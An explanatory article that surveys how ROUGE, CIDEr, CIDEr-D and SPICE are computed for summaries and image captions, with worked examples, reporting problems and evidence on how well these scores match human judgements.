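# How well ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE track human judgements of summaries and image captions

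## Summaries, captions and the scores given to them

An automatic summarisation system writes a short text that keeps the most important content of a longer one, and an image captioning system describes a picture in a sentence or so. People can judge the output of both kinds of system, but this is slow and costs money, and a developer may want to compare thousands of outputs after every change to a system. So researchers mostly use automatic metrics, which typically score a system's text by comparing it with one that a person wrote for the same document or picture. The best known are ROUGE for summaries, and CIDEr and SPICE for captions.

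### Two tasks with many right answers

One article in the CNN/DailyMail corpus, a standard collection of news stories with human-written highlights, is about a Queen's guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. One system's summary covered the fall, the guard getting up while his colleagues marched past, and the tourist who filmed it. Another system's summary opened with the hundreds of horrified onlookers and ended with a possible cause, the metal on the soles of the guard's boots. The article alone isn't enough to determine which selection is right, because a reader in a hurry might want only the fall, while someone writing about army footwear would want the detail about the boots.

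Captions can vary even more than summaries. For a photograph of an old man throwing bread to pigeons, "A man feeds pigeons in a park" and "Someone elderly scatters crumbs for birds near a bench" could both be accurate, yet they share no content word. In *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025) print a real photograph with several valid captions that differ in this way. They argue that a caption's quality depends on its purpose. A caption for a blind reader has to replace the picture, whereas a newspaper caption adds to a picture the reader can already see. One caption may name the Great Pyramid of Giza where another mentions only a pyramid. Most captioning research aims for captions that replace the picture, usually without names, though papers often leave this unstated.

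*References Matter* (2025) measured how much human summaries vary. It used three collections in which several people had summarised each document, and scored each person's summary against the others with ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average scores were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100. A competent writer can therefore score low simply by choosing different words and facts from other competent writers.

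### What people judge

When researchers ask people to rate summaries, they usually ask about several qualities separately. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, a large collection of human ratings, used four, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Coherence: the sentences build on one another and form an organised whole.
- Consistency: the source document supports every statement in the summary. Raters had to penalise invented facts.
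- Fluency: each sentence, taken alone, is grammatical and readable.
- Relevance: the summary contains the important content of the source and little else.

A single text can score high on one of these qualities and low on another, which an average over the four would hide. Three expert raters gave the summary that ended with the boots an average of 5.0 for consistency but 1.7 for fluency, as it also contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". A third summary of the same article averaged 4.7 for fluency but 2.0 for consistency, as it had the incident "caught on a manhole cover".

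Raters do not always distinguish between the four qualities, which matters because any metric has to match their judgements. Crowd workers' scores for three summaries all fell between 2.8 and 4.0 on every quality, while experts' averages for the same summaries ranged from 1.7 to 5.0. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summarisation in many languages, found near-zero agreement between annotators in early trials with the four qualities, and kept only coherence and consistency.

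Captions are usually rated for correctness, detail and fluency, though the names for these qualities vary. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, asked raters to judge precision, meaning how accurately the caption describes the image, and recall, meaning how much of the image's salient content it covers. There is a trade-off between the two, because a longer caption covers more but has more chances to be wrong. Raters also considered fluency, conciseness and inclusive language. Other collections are cruder. Flickr8k-Expert, an older set of ratings, uses a single scale from 1 to 4. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024) explains that 1 means the caption is unrelated to the image and 4 means it describes the image accurately.

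### Comparing a candidate with a reference

A metric scores a text, called the candidate, without access to human judgements of it. Most metrics compare the candidate with one or more references, which are texts that people wrote for the same document or image. The simplest comparison counts the n-grams they share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "lunar" is a 1-gram and "lunar surface" is a 2-gram.

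Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. (Kasai and colleagues' raters compare a caption with a picture; here the same two words describe a comparison between texts.) A short candidate can have high precision and low recall, and a rambling one the reverse, so many metrics combine them in an F-score, whose commonest form is the harmonic mean:

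F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) has a useful set of texts to test this on. It gives a 54-word reference about the purpose and results of the Apollo 11 mission, and four candidates. One follows the reference closely but falsely puts the landing on Mars, one is a correct paraphrase, one is true but very short, and one is irrelevant because it is about aircraft design. The results below come from counting single words, ignoring capitals, and letting each word of the reference match only once.

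| Candidate | Words | Matched | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False (Mars) | 34 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Correct paraphrase | 45 | 21 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| True but short | 13 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Irrelevant | 28 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The irrelevant text scores lowest, as it should. But the false text scores much higher than the true paraphrase, because only four of its 34 words ("land", "Mars" and "Martian" twice) are missing from the reference, while the paraphrase has "moon rocks" for "lunar samples" and "main goal" for "primary purpose". Six of the paraphrase's 21 matches are the word "the". Longer n-grams would favour the false text even more, because it shares twelve words in a row with the reference, while the paraphrase never shares more than four. Rudd and colleagues predict that the false text will outscore the paraphrase. They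 also expect the short candidate to do reasonably well on a recall-oriented score, but its recall is only 0.20.

An overlap metric scores a text by the words or n-grams it shares with a reference. BLEU and METEOR, which come from machine translation, are very often used alongside ROUGE and CIDEr. BLEU combines the precision of n-grams of several lengths, typically one to four words, and penalizes candidates that are too short. METEOR matches individual words, accepting shared stems and synonyms as well as exact matches, and combines precision and recall with some adjustment for word order. ROUGE began as a recall measure, while CIDEr gives less weight to n-grams that are common across the dataset. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that a parser finds in the captions.

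More references would help paraphrases score better. Rudd and colleagues recommend several for each item, but most summarisation datasets have only one, and it is not always good. For example, a CNN/DailyMail reference about the footballer Radamel Falcao ends by inviting the reader to click for more Manchester United news. Fabbri and colleagues' experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and 2.3 for relevance. A newer problem is that language models sometimes write better than the people who wrote the references. Reiter (2026) points out in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers evaluate text generation, that similarity to a human text makes no sense as a measure of quality when the output should be better than that text.

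### How far the field relies on a few scores

According to Reiter, by 2010 conferences expected translation papers to report BLEU and summarisation papers to report ROUGE, and human evaluation had become unusual at the main computational linguistics meetings. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) found that, of the papers that introduced new summarisation models at those meetings in 2021, 100% used ROUGE and 69% used nothing else.

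ROUGE has become only slightly less dominant since then. *References Matter* examined summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79% of them. It found BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning in context rather than by spelling, in 44%. Both figures are slightly low because the count includes some papers that had no outputs to evaluate.

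*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 on text generation of all kinds. About 95% used automatic metrics. The share using model judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare texts, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. Papers with a model judge were somewhat more likely to include human evaluation than papers without one, which gives some reason to doubt that model judges caused the decline. Only 37% of the papers with a model judge reported checking it against human ratings. In summarisation, ROUGE and BERTScore were still the most used automatic metrics in 2025.

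Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found that only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric came with a statement of the quality it should measure. A typical paper reports a ROUGE score and leaves the reader to decide whether it measures relevance, consistency, fluency or some combination. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that papers on generating long texts grew from around 30% to 50% of the total by 2025, while papers with human evaluation stayed at around 20%.

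Berger and colleagues reviewed 314 papers on English image captioning from 15 conferences and journals and found 71 automatic metrics. Since 2015, BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE have been far more common than the rest, although the use of other metrics has grown recently. These five agree less well with human ratings than the newer metrics in the survey. Every captioning paper from 2010 to 2014 included human evaluation, but the share fell after the release of MSCOCO, a large set of images with reference captions that made automatic scoring easy and human rating of the whole test set impractical. Overall, 94 papers (29.9%) used human evaluation. Of those, 19 reported whether their differences were statistically significant and 6 reported how far the raters agreed with one another, so readers can seldom tell how reliable the human evaluations are.

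### Three uses of one number

In *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, a 2022 post, Reiter describes a master's student who had run some popular summarisation models and got good ROUGE scores. The summaries were all deeply flawed, however, and many contained invented content that was unacceptable for the intended application. The student found this hard to accept because every paper he had read used ROUGE. Those papers use ROUGE to compare systems, but he had used it to judge whether his summaries were good. Metrics are also used in training, and evidence that a metric works for one of these uses does not show that it works for the others.

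Ranking systems is the use that tolerates the most error in a metric. A team with five summarisers runs them on the same few hundred documents and compares the average scores. The team needs to know whether the metric ranks whole systems as people would (system-level correlation). The metric can be badly wrong about many individual summaries, provided its errors do not favour one system over another. Even if the ranking is right, the top system may be poor. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish between selecting the best model and characterising how good it is, and they think current evaluation mainly does the first.

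A metric must be more reliable to score single outputs than to compare averages. A publisher who wants to stop bad summaries before they go out needs scores that are right for each summary, or at least for most of them individually (output-level correlation). A metric can track human judgements on average and still fail at this. Reiter's earlier review of research on BLEU, which Gehrmann and colleagues cite, concluded that BLEU is useful for diagnosis while developing translation systems but should not be used on individual segments of text.

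The third use of these metrics is as a training target. Several of the summarisers in Fabbri and colleagues' collection were trained partly on ROUGE. The system wrote a summary, the metric scored it, and the training procedure adjusted the system towards higher scores. Others learned from human preferences. For one of these, the developers fitted a reward function to 2,500 human judgements and trained the summariser to raise it. Training moves a system towards whatever scores well, so the metric ends up scoring text unlike the text it was tested on. The Apollo example suggests that a summary with familiar wording can get a high overlap score even if it names the wrong planet. Good correlation with human ratings of ordinary outputs is therefore not enough to show that a metric is a good training target. People also have to judge what the system writes after training and find it better than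 what it wrote before.

For which of these uses can ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE replace human judgements? Reporting ROUGE alone, as 69% of papers did, assumes that it can do so for ranking. Training on the score relies on the same assumption in the use where it is hardest to defend.

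## How ROUGE is computed

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a software package that computes several scores. Lin introduced it in the 2004 paper *ROUGE* because human evaluation takes so much time. Lin estimated that people would need over 3,000 hours to judge the summaries at one large evaluation, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), even on a few simple questions. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, papers most often report the F-scores of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

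### The formulas

ROUGE-N is n-gram recall. With one reference, the formula is:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate) / (all n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the candidate and reference share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. An n-gram's number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the two texts, so repeating "the" more often than the reference does adds no matches.

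ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Other words may stand in between. For a reference X of m words and a candidate Y of n words:

recall = LCS(X, Y) / m

precision = LCS(X, Y) / n

F = (1 + β²) × recall × precision / (recall + β² × precision)

β sets the weight of recall in the ROUGE-L score. With β = 1, the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With a very large β, which DUC used, it is essentially recall alone. Every word in the longest common subsequence also counts as a match in ROUGE-1, so ROUGE-L can never be higher than ROUGE-1 for the same pair of sentences.

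ROUGE-S counts skip-bigrams, which are pairs of words in sentence order with any number of words between them. Users can limit the gap (ROUGE-S4 allows at most four words), because otherwise pairs like "of" and "in" match by accident across a long sentence. ROUGE-SU adds single words to the count. ROUGE-W is a version of ROUGE-L that gives more credit when the matching words are consecutive.

### Lin's gunman example

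Lin compares these scores on a four-word reference, "police killed the gunman". The table gives the results for three candidates. All the sentences have the same length, so recall, precision and F-score are equal for each candidate.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/6 |
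| the gunman police killed | 4/4 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 2/6 |

Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" differs only in tense, while "the gunman kill police" reverses who killed whom. Both score 3/4 on ROUGE-1 because they contain every reference word except "killed". Both also score 1/3 on ROUGE-2 because "the gunman" is the only one of the reference's three adjacent word pairs that they contain.

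ROUGE-L scores "police kill the gunman" higher than "the gunman kill police" against the reference "police killed the gunman". The first sentence shares the sequence "police … the gunman" with the reference, which is three of the reference's four words. In the second, "police" comes last, so the longest shared sequence is "the gunman", two of the four words. ROUGE-S widens the gap, because the first sentence keeps three of the reference's six ordered word pairs and the second keeps one.

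The garbled "the gunman police killed" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order, and the highest ROUGE-2 score of the three. ROUGE-L gives it the same score as the sentence that reverses the meaning, because the LCS can include either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both. ROUGE-L ranks the first two candidates in the intuitive order only because of where the words happen to be, since it does not represent who did what.

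### Stemming and stop words

Stemming reduces words to a common stem, so that "killed" and "kill" match. With stemming, "police kill the gunman" becomes identical to the reference and scores 1 on every ROUGE measure. But "the gunman kill police" also scores 4/4 on ROUGE-1. It scores only 1/3 on ROUGE-2, where the two sentences were tied without stemming, and stays at 2/4 on ROUGE-L. Turning on stemming therefore raises ROUGE-1 by 25 points, on the usual scale of 0 to 100, for both the true sentence and the false one.

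Users can have the package delete stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") before counting. Without "the", the first two candidates both score 2/3 on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2. In the Apollo example, where six of the paraphrase's 21 matches were "the", deleting stop words would remove many accidental matches.

Removing stop words can also remove content. According to the documentation of Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, a rewrite of Lin's package, the original list had about 600 stop words, including numbers and the names of days and months. With that list, a summary that puts an event in the wrong month can score as high as a correct one. Google left stop-word removal out of its version, partly because the list has no clear licence.

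By default, the ROUGE software does not stem words or remove stop words, according to its guide, *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005).

### Two versions of ROUGE-L

The formula above treats each text as one sequence of words. For summaries of several sentences, Lin defined a summary-level version. For each reference sentence, it finds the LCS with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that appear in at least one LCS. In Lin's example, the reference sentence is w1 w2 w3 w4 w5. One candidate sentence shares w1 w2 with it and another shares w1 w3 w5. Together they cover four of the five words, so the score is 4/5.

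The two versions can give very different results. Suppose the reference is "Police killed the gunman. The mayor thanked them." and the candidate has the same two sentences in the opposite order. If each text is treated as a single sequence, the longest shared sequence is four words long, so ROUGE-L is 4/8. The summary-level version gives 8/8 because each reference sentence appears in full in the candidate.

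In Google's package, rougeL is the single-sequence version and rougeLsum is the summary-level one. For rougeLsum, the package splits text into sentences only at line breaks, unless the user turns on an option for sentence splitting. Without that option, a summary passed in as one unbroken paragraph gets the single-sequence score under the name rougeLsum. Papers often report either score as just "ROUGE-L".

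### One reference or several

ROUGE can combine several references into a single score in more than one way. Lin's formula for ROUGE-N adds up the matches over all references and divides by their total number of n-grams, so an n-gram counts more if several people used it. The 2004 paper also describes taking the score against the best-matching reference. It does this with a procedure called jackknifing, which leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score against the remaining ones, and averages the results. This allows a fair comparison between system summaries and human ones, which are usually references themselves.

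If a candidate scores 50, 40 and 30 against three references, averaging gives 40, taking the best match gives 50 and jackknifing gives 46.7. Lin's 2005 guide makes averaging the default and recommends it for summarization because a document can have several different but equally good summaries. Best match suits translation, where agreeing with one correct translation is enough. However, Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, a module in a popular Python library, uses best match by default.

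The choice of references matters even more than how they are combined. *References Matter* compared human summaries of the same news article with one another using best-match ROUGE-1, and the highest and lowest scores differed by about 35 points on average. The outputs of all the summarisation systems for an article spanned less than 20 points. The study also ranked the systems repeatedly with randomly drawn references. With one reference per article, as in most datasets, two draws often produced different ROUGE rankings. Best-match ROUGE needed five to ten references before its rankings were as stable as those of BERTScore with one. Averaging over references gave more stable rankings than taking the best match.

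### Recall, F-score and length

Recall divides the number of matches by the length of the reference, so adding words to a summary can raise recall but never lower it. A system could therefore get a very high ROUGE-1 recall by copying out the entire article.

This did no harm in the setting for which Lin designed ROUGE. The DUC tasks listed in *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* all fixed the length of the summary, at between 10 and 400 words at first and at 75 or 665 bytes in 2004. The package can enforce such a limit by scoring only the words or bytes that fall within it. When every system has the same space, recall measures how well each one uses it. Later neural summarisers choose their own length, and Lin's guide recommends precision and F-score when there is no limit.

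The F-score reduces the advantage of length but doesn't remove it. Suppose a candidate of c words shares M words with a reference of r words. Precision is M/c and recall is M/r, and the harmonic mean of the two simplifies to:

F = 2M / (c + r)

Adding words to a summary therefore raises its F-score whenever the fraction of added words that match the reference is greater than F/2. For a summary with an F-score of 0.40, more than one added word in five must match, and many of those matches can be articles and prepositions. As the summary grows, fewer unmatched reference words remain, so the fraction of added words that match eventually drops below F/2 and the score starts to fall.

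*Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) showed this rise and fall with a baseline that writes headlines by copying the first n words of the source. Researchers usually set n to 8. Changing only n, the F-score peaked at around 18 words, where ROUGE-1 was 4.2 points higher. For comparison, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) surveyed papers from 2020 and 2021 that proposed new summarisers for CNN/DailyMail, and found an average gap of 0.49 ROUGE-1 points between the two best systems in each. The length effect is more than eight times that gap, although the datasets differ.

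Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found a similar non-linear pattern when one system wrote summaries of different lengths. They proposed dividing a system's score by that of a random system with the same average length. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* recommends a simpler remedy, which is to report average length and compare only systems with similar lengths.

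Systems with equal F-scores can also write summaries of different lengths. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compared recent systems on CNN/DailyMail and found that GSum's summaries were about 40% longer than GLOBAL's, with nearly the same ROUGE-1. Some readers would prefer the longer summaries and others the shorter, but they couldn't use ROUGE-1 to tell which system suits them.

### Why paraphrases lose more than errors

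Every ROUGE formula treats two words as either matching or not, and ignores how much each word matters to the meaning. The CNN/DailyMail references average about 55 words. If a candidate copies a 55-word reference but changes one word, its ROUGE-1 falls by 1/55, or 1.8 points. If that word is in mid-text, the change also breaks two of the 54 pairs of adjacent words, which lowers ROUGE-2 by 3.7 points. The scores fall by the same amount whether the new word is a synonym or the name of the wrong person.

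One wrong name lowers a summary's ROUGE-1 score by 1.8 points and its ROUGE-2 score by 3.7. A paraphrase changes many words, so it loses many times as much. Ten scattered synonyms lower ROUGE-1 by 18 points and ROUGE-2 by up to 37, though a reader would surely prefer them to the wrong name.

Ganesan (2018) tried to fix the synonym problem in *ROUGE 2.0* by counting synonyms as matches. In one example, using a variant that counts only nouns and adjectives, this raised the F-score from 0.73 to 0.91. The wrong name still counts as only one mismatch under this method.

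Negation can lower the score even less, because it only adds a word. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) gives the example "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and a second version with "not" after "am". If the positive sentence is the reference, the negated candidate contains all seven of its words in the right order, so recall is 1 for both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. Precision is 7/8, so the F-score is still 0.93. The ROUGE-2 F-score falls further, to 0.77, because "not" separates "am" from "writing". Stop-word lists often include "not", and removing the words on such a list makes the two sentences identical.

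ROUGE also barely penalizes swapping two names that both belong in the summary. If a 55-word candidate copies the reference but has "the gunman killed police" for "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-1 stays at 100 and ROUGE-L drops by less than four points. The same reversal lowered ROUGE-L to half its maximum in Lin's example only because the sentence was four words long.

Real summarisers made small errors like these, at least in 2019. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that their factual mistakes most often involved wrong names, numbers and pronouns, and less often negation. Such a mistake typically changes a word or two.

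ROUGE also misses factual errors because its formula doesn't use the source document. A true and useful detail that the reference writer left out lowers the candidate's score as much as an invented one of the same length. BERTScore, which matches words more softly, can't detect factual inconsistencies either, according to *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025).

### Unreported settings and faulty packages

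To interpret a score such as "ROUGE-1: 44.2", a reader needs to know whether it is recall or F-score, whether the researchers used stemming, how they treated stop words and multiple references, and which software they ran. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most left out settings needed to reproduce the scores. The settings also varied enough between papers to make many published comparisons unreliable.

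Grusky examined citations to ROUGE packages and found that 76% were to packages with scoring errors. According to Google's documentation, some Python versions give different results from Lin's original program, which makes it hard to compare new scores with published ones. Even packages that aim to match the original can differ from it. For example, Gehrmann and colleagues note that the most popular Python version has a different stop-word list.

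Lin's original program also had a bug, which Lin's 2005 guide reports: earlier releases of version 1.5 left the last item of the test set out of the average. That hardly matters with hundreds of documents. Ganesan found a larger discrepancy when checking a new Java version against Lin's program, which seemed to add 1 to all counts for n-grams longer than one word. The published formula doesn't do this. If the program adds 1 to both the matches and the total, the ROUGE-2 of "police kill the gunman" rises from 1/3 to 2/4.

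Scores for longer texts would shift much less, but the gaps between competing systems are small too. When two papers report scores half a point apart, the difference may come from the summaries, a setting or a bug. Grusky found that papers rarely cite their ROUGE software, so readers usually can't tell the cause.

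## How CIDEr and SPICE are computed

ROUGE counts every matching word the same, so matching "the" adds as much to the score as matching "gunman". CIDEr and SPICE, both designed for image captions, avoid this. CIDEr gives rarer n-grams more weight, and SPICE doesn't use n-grams.

### CIDEr: rare n-grams count for more

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation) to measure how close a caption comes to what most people write about an image. They kept this separate from the question of which caption is best, because they had noticed that the caption people prefer is often not the most typical one. For example, people who chose the better of two captions often favoured the longer one.

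CIDEr first reduces words to their stems and lists the candidate's n-grams of one to four words. Each n-gram then gets a weight known as tf-idf (term frequency times inverse document frequency):

weight = (count in the caption / number of n-grams in the caption) × log(number of images / number of images with the n-gram in any reference)

The logarithm is zero for an n-gram that occurs in the references of every image, and largest for one that occurs with only a single image. For each n, the weights of a caption form a vector, which is a list with one number per n-gram. CIDEr compares the candidate c with a reference s by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

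cos(c, s) = Σ cₖsₖ / (√Σcₖ² × √Σsₖ²)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors are proportional and 0 if they share no n-gram with any weight. It reflects both precision and recall, because an n-gram that only one of the two captions contains adds to the denominator and not to the numerator. The final score averages the cosines over the m references and over the four lengths of n-gram:

CIDEr = 1/4 × Σₙ (1/m × Σⱼ cosₙ(c, sⱼ))

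Suppose an image in a dataset of 10,000 has one reference caption, "a man feeds pigeons". The weights use base-10 logarithms. Changing the base would multiply every weight by the same number, so the cosines would stay the same.

| Word | Images with the word in a reference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 | 0 |
| man, woman | 1,000 each | 1 |
| feeds, paints, photographs | 100 each | 2 |
| pigeons, fences | 10 each | 3 |

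The candidate "a man paints fences" shares "a" and "man" with the reference, and "a woman photographs pigeons" shares "a" and "pigeons". Each matches two words out of four, so both score 0.50 on ROUGE-1. For single words, all three captions have weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the denominator of the cosine is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. "Man" contributes 1/14 to the cosine and "pigeons" contributes 9/14.

For pairs of words, suppose that "a man" has weight 1 and the two other pairs in each caption are rarer, with weights 3 and 4. Sharing "a man" then adds 1/26 to the cosine. No candidate shares three or four words in a row with the reference.

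| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | cos₁ | cos₂ | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man paints fences | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| a woman photographs pigeons | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.16 |

CIDEr gives rarer phrases more weight, so a very common phrase adds almost nothing to the score even though it counts twice, once as single words and once as a pair. Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr without the rarity weights and found that it matched human judgements of similarity much less well.

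Rare words aren't always important, though. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2016) points out that the weights sometimes favour unimportant details. The weights can also lower the score of a caption that uses an unusual synonym. Published CIDEr code treats an n-gram that occurs in no reference as if it occurred with one image, which gives it the highest possible weight. If "doves" is such a word, it has weight 4 in the example, and "a man feeds doves" gets a single-word cosine of 0.29. If "ducks" is as common in the dataset as "pigeons", "a man feeds ducks" gets 0.36 despite naming the wrong bird, because "ducks" is less rare than "doves".

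### What averaging over references does

CIDEr averages over the references, so a word adds more to the score if more references contain it. A candidate that copies one of three references exactly but has nothing in common with the other two scores 1/3. Under the best-match rule that some ROUGE software uses, it would get the maximum score. Vedantam and colleagues also tried taking the best match, and it did slightly worse than averaging.

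They illustrate the effect with 48 human captions of a man fishing from a canoe, each scored against the other 47. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" came first. "A lone fisherman in a rowboat on an empty lake" came last, one place below "A man is rowing a man in a river". Most readers would call the last caption better than the one above it. But few of the people who described this picture used "fisherman" or "rowboat", while many began with "a man is".

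CIDEr measures how typical a caption is, but a good caption can be atypical. Vedantam and colleagues argue that similarity to human sentences captures grammar, salience and accuracy without anyone having to define them. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which still scores traffic descriptions with CIDEr and SPICE, repeats this claim. The argument is weak for grammar because CIDEr compares sequences of at most four words, and a sentence can be correct in every stretch of four words yet make no sense as a whole. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, found that captioning models could even raise their scores by ending captions with fragments such as "in front of".

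### CIDEr-D, the version in common use

A metric is open to gaming if a text that people judge poor can score high on it. Vedantam and colleagues expected this to happen once developers optimised systems for CIDEr, so they also published a modified version, CIDEr-D:

CIDEr-Dₙ = 10/m × Σⱼ exp(−(l(c) − l(sⱼ))² / 2σ²) × Σₖ min(cₖ, sⱼₖ)sⱼₖ / (‖c‖ ‖sⱼ‖), with σ = 6

Here l is the length of a caption in words and ‖c‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. As before, the final score is the average over n from 1 to 4. CIDEr-D differs from CIDEr in four ways:

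- It does not stem words, so a candidate has to use the right form.
- It clips counts: repeating an n-gram more often than the reference does earns nothing extra.
- It multiplies each similarity by a Gaussian penalty, which shrinks as the lengths of candidate and reference diverge.
- It multiplies the result by 10, to bring the numbers closer to those of other metrics.

Clipping stops a caption from raising its score by repeating a heavily weighted word. "A woman photographs pigeons" has a single-word cosine of 0.64 with the reference "a man feeds pigeons". Under the original CIDEr, changing the caption to "a woman photographs pigeons pigeons pigeons" raises the cosine to 0.78, because the repetition turns the candidate's vector towards the reference's most heavily weighted word. With clipping, the two extra occurrences of "pigeons" add nothing to the numerator but still lengthen the candidate's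 vector, so the similarity falls to 0.26. The length penalty lowers it to 0.25.

The penalty depends only on the difference in words:

| Difference in length | Similarity multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.95 |
| 6 words | 0.61 |
| 12 words | 0.14 |
| 20 words | 0.004 |

This length penalty suits COCO's short captions but not longer descriptions. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) reports that COCO captions average 10.5 words, with a standard deviation of 2.2, while its own dataset of Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram averages 37.8 words, with a standard deviation of 26.8. A 40-word description with a 60-word reference keeps 0.4% of its similarity, whereas a seven-word caption with a reference of 10.5 words keeps 84%, although both are a third shorter than their references. The paper therefore proposes CIDEr-R, which divides the difference in length by the length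 of the reference, so that both captions would keep 89%, and penalises repeated words separately.

Vedantam and colleagues report that CIDEr and CIDEr-D rank sentences very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. That figure comes from captions nobody had optimised for either metric, so it is weak evidence of how the two compare on captions written to exploit CIDEr.

### Reading a CIDEr score

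A score labelled "CIDEr" is often CIDEr-D. The COCO evaluation server adopted CIDEr-D, as Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, explain. The scorer by Lin and Vedantam, in *Source code for xmodaler.scorer.cider*, clips counts and applies the Gaussian penalty, then returns the result under the name "CIDEr". (This is Tsung-Yi Lin, not the Lin who wrote ROUGE.)

Both this scorer and *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.cider_d*, from the Python caption-metrics library aac-metrics, also depart slightly from the printed formula by using raw n-gram counts without dividing them by the caption's total. This makes no difference in the original CIDEr, where the division cancels out in the cosine, but it does not always cancel with clipping. The printed formula would penalize candidates shorter than the reference more than the code does.

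CIDEr-D runs from 0 to 10, and papers usually multiply it by 100, so a reported score of 120 means 1.2 out of 10, not 120%. Only a candidate identical to all its references could score 10, and people describe pictures too differently for that. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each COCO test image and scored it like a system's output. These captions averaged 0.854 with five references per image and 0.910 with 40.

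The score also depends on the other images in the test set, since they determine the rarity weights. In a test set of only pigeon photographs, "pigeons" could have a weight of zero. If the test set has a single image, every n-gram in the references occurs with every image. The documentation of Vedantam's code warns that the score is then zero, whatever the caption, and recommends using weights from the COCO validation set when scoring one or a few images. Two CIDEr scores are comparable only if they come from the same images, references and weights.

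### SPICE: from captions to a graph

SPICE (Semantic Propositional Image Caption Evaluation; Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) is based on the idea that people judge a caption by checking its claims. The paper lists six claims in "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court": there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it. SPICE tries to extract such claims from the candidate and reference captions and count how many match. Like CIDEr, it does not use the image.

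To extract a scene graph, SPICE first uses a dependency parser to work out the grammatical links between words, for example that "young" modifies "girl". It then simplifies expressions of quantity, resolves pronouns and handles plurals, and applies nine hand-written rules that turn the links into a graph of objects, their attributes, and the relations between objects. Every noun becomes an object, even if the parser finds nothing connected to it. Earlier work on translation had built similar comparisons around verbs, but captions often lack a meaningful verb, as in "a very tall building with a train sitting next to it".

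SPICE treats numbers as attributes, so "two women" is one object, woman, with the attribute "two". A caption with "three women" instead would therefore get a single error, for the wrong number.

SPICE parses each reference caption separately and merges the results into one graph, combining objects whose names are synonyms. Suppose all five reference captions for an image mention a table, but only one says it is white. The merged graph contains "table" once and "white" once, so the two count equally. CIDEr averages over the references, so it would give more credit to the detail that more people mentioned.

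### Tuples and the F1 score

SPICE next turns each graph into a set of tuples. An object gives a tuple of one element, an attribute two, and a relation three. The girl on the court gives six:

(girl), (court), (girl, young), (girl, standing), (court, tennis), (girl, on top of, court)

Suppose the references for this image merge into a graph with ten tuples:

(girl), (court), (racket), (net), (girl, young), (girl, standing), (court, tennis), (racket, red), (girl, on, court), (girl, hold, racket)

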